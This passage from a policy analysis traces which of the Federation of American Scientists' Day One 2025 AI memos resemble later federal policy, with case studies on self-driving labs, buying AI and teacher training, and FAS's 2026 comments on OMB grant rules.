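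The six titles refer to reliability, security, assurance and American leadership, but none contains the word "safety". The most ambitious, FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposed turning CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, into a much larger body called CAISI+. CAISI+ would test models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour such as deception, fund research on controlling AI, and warn the president directly about severe threats. Its director could call emergency meetings of senior national security officials.

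CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, whereas CAISI had about $10 million. Much of the extra cost is for security. Some tests require a copy of the model itself, which a hostile government might try to steal, so the memo called for a computing centre cut off from outside networks and able to withstand attacks by other states. If the government could not build one in time, CAISI+ could not hold the models safely, and its testing would suffer badly.

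FAS's *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* covered research into why AI models behave as they do. The author warned that reliable methods might be five to ten years away, while some experts expected AI with human-level general abilities as early as 2027. The memo recommended more federal funding, joint research between agencies and AI companies, and a preference for interpretable systems when the government buys AI for high-stakes work. That preference would be hard to apply because, as the author acknowledged, there was no agreed way to rank systems by how well people understood them. The author hoped the research would produce one.

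The other four were narrower. One recommended that the Pentagon adopt standard benchmarks for AI safety and performance, according to FAS's *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. Another called for a way to assess the risks of AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, and a third proposed grants to help state and local governments deal with AI threats. The last called for including research on AI assurance and security in the administration's forthcoming AI Action Plan and proposed a research consortium of government and companies, according to *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a summary by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

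These memos were closer to what researchers mean by AI safety than most of the Day One memos that FAS had filed under that heading. Their vocabulary suited the new administration, but their proposals went further than before on extreme risks. FAS also kept the programme going, and announced in October 2026 that more than 3,700 people had applied for that autumn's round.

FAS pursued its older concerns through a separate project with the Kapor Foundation. FAS's *Policy Sprint* (2025) invited proposals on "fair and trustworthy" AI by 20 November 2025 and offered $2,000 for each completed memo. Each applicant had to identify a specific harm, document it and say which government body should act. The topics included biased algorithms, surveillance, and the treatment of people who label data for AI companies. The call uses "fairness" throughout instead of "equity", though the subject is much the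 same.

FAS broadened its audience by inviting memos for state, local, tribal and territorial governments as well as federal ones, and asked how other jurisdictions could adapt each idea. An author whose proposal had no prospects in Washington could now take it to a state education department or a city's technology office. In 2025, FAS also acquired MetroLab Network, a nonprofit that works on state and local science policy. In his letter for that year's annual report, Correa called the changes in federal funding and priorities "seismic" and said that scientists could not simply hope for a return to the status quo. He also rejected a future in which science gave way to "deep politicization and partisanship".

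FAS changed more than its wording. It looked beyond the federal government, and it framed its case to the White House around waste, security and national leadership. But the fellowship and the Kapor project are weak evidence that FAS gave up its earlier aims to please the administration, and its response to the administration's science policy in 2026 is evidence that it didn't.

### Support and opposition in 2026

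FAS's *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?* responded to *Science: A New Golden Age*, in which Kratsios set out OSTP's vision for American research. FAS called that report "a serious reimagining" of the scientific enterprise and welcomed OSTP's interest in testing which ways of funding science work best. It doubted whether agencies could carry out the plans. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, was trained on data that scientists had collected and organised over decades, and FAS pointed out that many fields have no similar data.

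FAS was much harsher about OMB. On 29 May 2026 OMB proposed to revise the Uniform Guidance, the rulebook to which Bateyko had wanted to add AI risk assessments. Under the proposal, political appointees would review every discretionary grant before an agency awarded it, and could not simply defer to expert reviewers. Agencies could also end a grant that no longer matched their priorities. In a blog post, FAS compared part of the proposal to a loyalty test that Congress had considered for scientists in 1949, and said that appointees were using the administration's "gold standard science" policy to override scientific judgement. It still gave OMB credit for simpler funding notices and for encouraging multi-year grants, and agreed that expert review had become slow and risk-averse.

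In its formal comment, FAS asked OMB to reconsider the changes or at least analyse their costs properly. It estimated that new limits on paying for publication would affect $125 million to $185 million a year in costs at the National Science Foundation alone, above the $100 million threshold at which a full cost-benefit analysis is required. FAS also drafted replacement text in case OMB went ahead. Appointees would have 30 days to review a grant, and would have to publish their criteria in advance and explain any refusal in writing. For terminations, FAS asked for 90 days' notice and a right of appeal. It said it was offering these terms as a minimum and was not endorsing the changes.

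## What notice the memos received and where federal policy came to resemble them

On 4 November 2024, the day before the election, Erik (2024), a blogger at the consultancy EntreWorks, recommended Day One 2025 to his readers. He used to read and write guides to candidates' policies, and he was pleased that FAS was keeping the tradition alive. He mentioned "hundreds of policy memos" and named three, on a national centre for AI in education, apprenticeships and the bioeconomy. The one on AI came from the earlier sprint on legislation, and most of the open call's own memos had yet to appear, so his post is not evidence of how the new AI memos were received.

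That is weak evidence that the memos drew public notice. Members of Congress took up versions of the incident database and the NIST foundation, but other organisations had campaigned for both.

FAS has not claimed much for this round either. The totals it advertises for the whole programme date from before the call, and it was still giving the same ones around the inauguration in January 2025. On the project's current page, FAS omits the totals and credits its authors' ideas with more general results, such as bringing "leading talent into government". In his letter for the 2025 annual report, Correa highlights FAS's work on wildfires, extreme heat, and what AI means for biological risks and nuclear weapons, but does not mention Day One 2025.

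### How to tell whether a memo had influence

A policy can resemble a memo because officials used the memo, because they drew on the same earlier work as its author, or because the idea was fairly obvious. Three tests help to separate these:

- **Citation:** an official cites the memo or credits its author.
- **Appointment:** the author enters government and works on the same subject.
- **Copying:** the policy has specific features of the memo that no earlier proposal had.

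A citation would be the most direct evidence that a memo influenced policy, but White House documents rarely credit think tanks, so the lack of one proves little. The appointment of a memo's author shows how an idea could have reached the White House, although the author would have brought it there even without FAS's help. A feature shared by a memo and a policy is persuasive evidence of copying only if it is so unusual that two people would be unlikely to come up with it separately.

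Three of the AI memos have a later federal policy close enough to compare. They deal with self-driving labs, buying AI and training teachers.

### Dean Ball's self-driving labs

Materials scientists still do much of their searching by hand. A graduate student picks a combination of elements, makes it, measures it, changes something and tries again, and there are far more possible combinations than anyone could test. Ball (2024), in *Accelerating Materials Science with AI and Robotics*, proposed that the Energy Department speed this up with AI models and self-driving labs, where robots run experiments and AI helps choose the next one under human supervision. FAS published the memo on 26 November 2024. It has five parts:

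- assemble large physics and chemistry datasets for training AI ($100 million)
- develop AI models for discovering materials, alone or with companies ($10 million to $100 million)
- build one or two pilot self-driving labs ($20 million to $40 million)
- make such labs a priority of FASST, the department's existing plan for AI in science
- have the department's new charitable foundation support fellowships and partnerships for the datasets and models

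The three items with prices add up to $130 million to $240 million. Ball gave no timetable or running costs.

The models would predict a material's properties and suggest materials that might have a desired set of properties. The labs would then make and test the suggestions around the clock. Their results, including the failures that scientists seldom publish, would become training data for the models. Researchers across the country could apply to use the labs, as they already do with the department's supercomputers.

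Ball chose the Energy Department because its national laboratories have decades of experimental data, but he acknowledged that the data are scattered among facilities with incompatible systems and rules. Some of the data are too sensitive to share, and for those he pointed to federated learning, which trains a model on several datasets without pooling them.

Ball's memo clearly passes the appointment test. MeriTalk reported that OSTP hired him as a senior policy adviser on AI when he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. He started in mid-April 2025 and announced his departure on 11 August, less than three weeks after the White House published its AI Action Plan. He said in an interview for Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that he "personally held the pen" for most of the drafting. Agencies often sent in conflicting comments,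 and whoever was drafting decided between them. Ball has since gone to OpenAI to lead a team working on AI policy and the company's internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

The plan's science section contains much of his argument. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as it appears in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, warns that AI predictions "are of little use" unless scientists can also do more experiments. It recommends that several agencies invest in "automated cloud-enabled labs", which researchers can use remotely. The passage cites no source.

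The Action Plan's wording is closer to Ball's longer brief for Mercatus than to his FAS memo. *The Future of Materials Science* (Ball, 2025), published in March, called for "robotic cloud laboratories" and a move from "artisanal" to "industrial" science. Ball was also more careful there about what AI had achieved. Google DeepMind had announced that its GNoME model had discovered millions of new materials, but two materials scientists who examined the results found no strikingly novel compounds. Ball concluded that better models would not be enough without many more experiments, which is also the Action Plan's argument.

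In the FAS memo, Ball wrote that self-driving labs for materials were fairly safe, but that a cloud lab with DNA-synthesis machines would have to screen orders for dangerous pathogens. The Action Plan recommended automated labs for biology too, an area he had treated as riskier.

It is harder to show that federal policy copied the memo, because FAS had published a similar proposal ten months earlier. In *Automating Scientific Discovery*, Yang (2024) suggested a contest run by ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for high-risk research, that would give six teams $5 million each to build a self-driving lab. He also proposed $50 million for shared facilities at the national laboratories and $18 million for an organisation to design open-source parts. He had some evidence that the method worked. At Boston University, a robot and an AI system had gone through 25,000 designs for a structure that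 absorbs energy when crushed, and produced the best one on record.

| | Yang, January 2024 | Ball, November 2024 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies | mainly the Energy Department | Energy Department | National Science Foundation (NSF), Energy Department, NIST and others |
| Fields | materials | materials | engineering, materials, chemistry, biology, neuroscience |
| Labs | six competing teams, plus shared national facilities | one or two pilots, later open to other researchers | no number given |
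| Data and models | AI chooses the next design to test | new datasets and large AI models | better datasets and rules for sharing them |
| Cost | $98 million | $130 million to $240 million | none given |

Ball's main addition to Yang's plan was the large datasets and models, but he acknowledged that the Energy Department had already proposed such models under FASST. Yang pointed out that the national laboratories had also named self-driving labs as a major use of AI. So the Action Plan's resemblance to the memo does not show that anyone copied the memo.

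A more distinctive link to FAS is the plan's recommendation of long-term agreements to support "Focused-Research Organizations", the model from the Day One Project's first round. Yang wanted one to design his open-source parts. But several such organizations already existed by then, so officials could easily have heard of them elsewhere, and any credit would go mainly to the 2020 memo.

On 24 November 2025, after Ball had left, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The order put the Energy Department in charge of a shared platform for AI-driven science, combining the national laboratories' supercomputers and data with new scientific models, and called for a review of the laboratories' robotic labs. The order is closer to Ball's memo than the Action Plan was, because it has the same lead department and the same three elements of data, models and labs. It is also close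 to FASST.

The mission is far larger than Ball suggested. In July 2026 federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to it and chose 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. The NSF's share included $380 million for 20 "autonomous laboratory nodes", GovConWire reported. That averages $19 million each, about what Ball thought a pilot lab would cost.

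The administration was less generous to the rest of science. *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the administration's 2026 budget request would have added money for AI in many of the NSF's research directorates while cutting those same directorates by 40 to 75 per cent. Ball assumed in the memo that scientists would be available to direct the labs and interpret the results.

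Ball probably influenced federal policy on automated science, but FAS's role is much less certain. FAS published his proposal before Mercatus did, and its editors may have helped him develop it. However, once he was drafting the Action Plan himself, he did not need a memo to bring the idea to the White House.

### Clara Langevin's guide to buying AI

Clara Langevin's FAS memo of 8 January 2025, *A National Guidance Platform for AI Acquisition*, addresses a problem in how the federal government buys AI. Officials have to follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, as well as OMB's memoranda on AI and their own agency's policies. Agency staff and vendors told Langevin that they did not know when in a purchase to assess the system's risks.

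She took her solution from Brazil, where the development ministry runs CPIN, an online guide to buying innovative products. It looks like a subway map. An official answers a questionnaire, and the site recommends a "line", or purchasing method. Each stop is a stage of the process, with the relevant rules, advice on risks and suggested contract language. The guide adds no requirements of its own, and anyone can read it. In 2023 Brazil's federal audit court recognised it as an important resource for public servants.

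For the American version, a working group led by OMB's procurement office would first list every rule that affects AI purchases, look for gaps, and fill them with non-binding advice written with vendors, academics and civil society groups. GSA, which runs much of the government's purchasing, would then help build the site with the US Digital Service, a White House technology team. Officials would get training in using it.

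Langevin did not estimate the cost. The site would need constant updating, as she recognised, and an out-of-date guide to procurement law could be worse than none. The plan ran into trouble twelve days after FAS published it, when Trump turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort.

On 3 April 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI, replacing a Biden memorandum that Langevin had wanted the site to explain. It directed GSA to publish guides within 100 days to help officials buy AI and, within 200 days, to create an online repository where agencies could share tools and information, such as standard contract clauses and negotiated prices. M-25-22 also covers the stages of a purchase in order, from deciding what the agency needs to closing the contract.

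GSA was therefore to provide central online help with buying AI, much as Langevin proposed. But OMB did not ask for the distinctive features of her plan, which were the questionnaire, the subway map and a single site linking each rule to a stage of the purchase. Only federal agencies can use the repository, whereas she wanted vendors and the public to see everything, partly so that smaller companies could compete. Before she wrote, GSA had already published a guide to buying generative AI, which she described as a similar tool. Biden's 2023 executive order had suggested such a guide.

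The Action Plan then called for an "AI procurement toolbox", which GSA would manage with OMB. Agencies would use it to choose among several AI models, adapt them and see how other agencies were using AI. The toolbox seems closer to a catalogue of models than to a guide to the rules.

The memo fails the appointment test because Langevin was still writing for FAS in 2026. Its similarities to federal policy are real but general, and an official who had read only GSA's earlier guide could have come up with the same tasks.

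### Training teachers for AI

FAS published the teachers' memo, *America's Teachers Innovate*, on 20 November 2024. In it, Drozda, Mote and colleagues (2024) argued that American schools could not teach students about AI while they were short of teachers. About 55,000 teaching posts were vacant that year, and the number of people completing teacher training had fallen by a quarter in a decade. The memo called for 100,000 more people to complete teaching degrees each year.

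They proposed eight actions for OSTP to coordinate, most of them within the new president's first 100 days:

1. a national competition to find the best ways to recruit and train teachers for "the era of AI"
2. scholarships for teachers to take master's degrees in AI and data science
3. priority for AI and computing in existing grants for teacher training
4. a White House meeting of 100 teacher-training programmes
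5. the return of the White House Science Fair, which ended in 2017, with a new online Data Science Fair for student projects
6. a recruitment campaign announced in the State of the Union address, with up to $17,500 in loan forgiveness for teachers of AI and related subjects
7. better forecasts of teacher shortages
8. at least three NSF-funded centres, instead of one, to bring research on teaching AI and computing into schools

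The authors priced the competition at $5 million and the centres at $10 million, but left OMB to calculate the cost of the loan forgiveness, which could easily be the largest expense. They also suggested using the existing 100Kin10 network for the competition, without mentioning that one of them, Talia Milgrom-Elcott, had founded it.

Trump signed Executive Order 14277, "Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth", on 23 April 2025, within his first 100 days. It created a task force chaired by OSTP's director and a Presidential AI Challenge for students and educators. It directed the Education Department to prioritize AI in teacher-training grants, the NSF to prioritize research on AI in education, and the Labor Department to expand apprenticeships in AI-related work.

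The closest match is the Presidential AI Challenge, in which student teams use AI to tackle problems in their communities. The proposed Data Science Fair would have done much the same. Kratsios spoke at a White House awards ceremony for the first national champions on 9 June 2026, according to a caption in Dahlkamp's *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (2026). The order also puts OSTP in the lead and uses training grants as the authors suggested.

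None of these ideas was new. The Data Science Fair was an update of an Obama-era event. In *Establish a Teacher AI Literacy Development Program*, Bickerstaff, DePriest and Crouch (2024) had asked Congress in June 2024 to fund AI training for teachers through the NSF. Senator Maria Cantwell told a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in September 2025 that the administration's AI plan covered the same issues, including education and training, as about seven bipartisan bills the committee had approved (*AI've Got a Plan*, 2026).

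The administration adopted the AI part of the agenda, but its order also left out most of the memo's proposals for the teaching profession. It contains little on teacher shortages and has no recruitment target or loan forgiveness. As part of its campaign against diversity programmes, the Education Department had already cancelled nearly all the grants in February 2025 under two teacher-training programmes that the memo proposed to steer towards AI, Teacher Quality Partnership and SEED. The Supreme Court let the cancellations take effect while a lawsuit continued, less than three weeks before Trump signed the order.

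### Proposals that federal policy went against

Federal policy moved away from several of the other memos, most clearly on bias. Whitmer and Beiting-Parrish had proposed bias reviews of classroom AI, and Langevin wanted agencies to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework when they bought AI. All three were worried about systems that work worse for some groups of people. The administration was worried about political slant instead, and its Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The plan also said the government should contract only with developers of leading language models who keep their models free from "top-down ideological bias".

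Some memos relied on federal bodies that the new administration then cut back or disbanded. Nicole Fuller and Lindsay Kubatzky asked for more investment in the Education Department's civil rights office, to protect students with disabilities from the effects of monitoring software. In March 2025 the department closed seven of that office's twelve regional branches. Christina Del Greco proposed that a federal advisory committee on newborn screening recommend how states should store babies' DNA samples and who should have access to them. The health department disbanded the committee in April.

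Shivam Saran had asked for stronger antitrust enforcement. The Action Plan instead ordered a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years to ensure that none relied on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The review covered more than antitrust, but it encouraged the agency to be more restrained.

The administration shared Dan Bateyko's view that federal grants could shape how others govern AI. Bateyko wanted agencies to make grantees adopt safeguards. The Action Plan told agencies with AI-related funding to consider each state's AI regulations, and to limit funding if those regulations might make it less effective.
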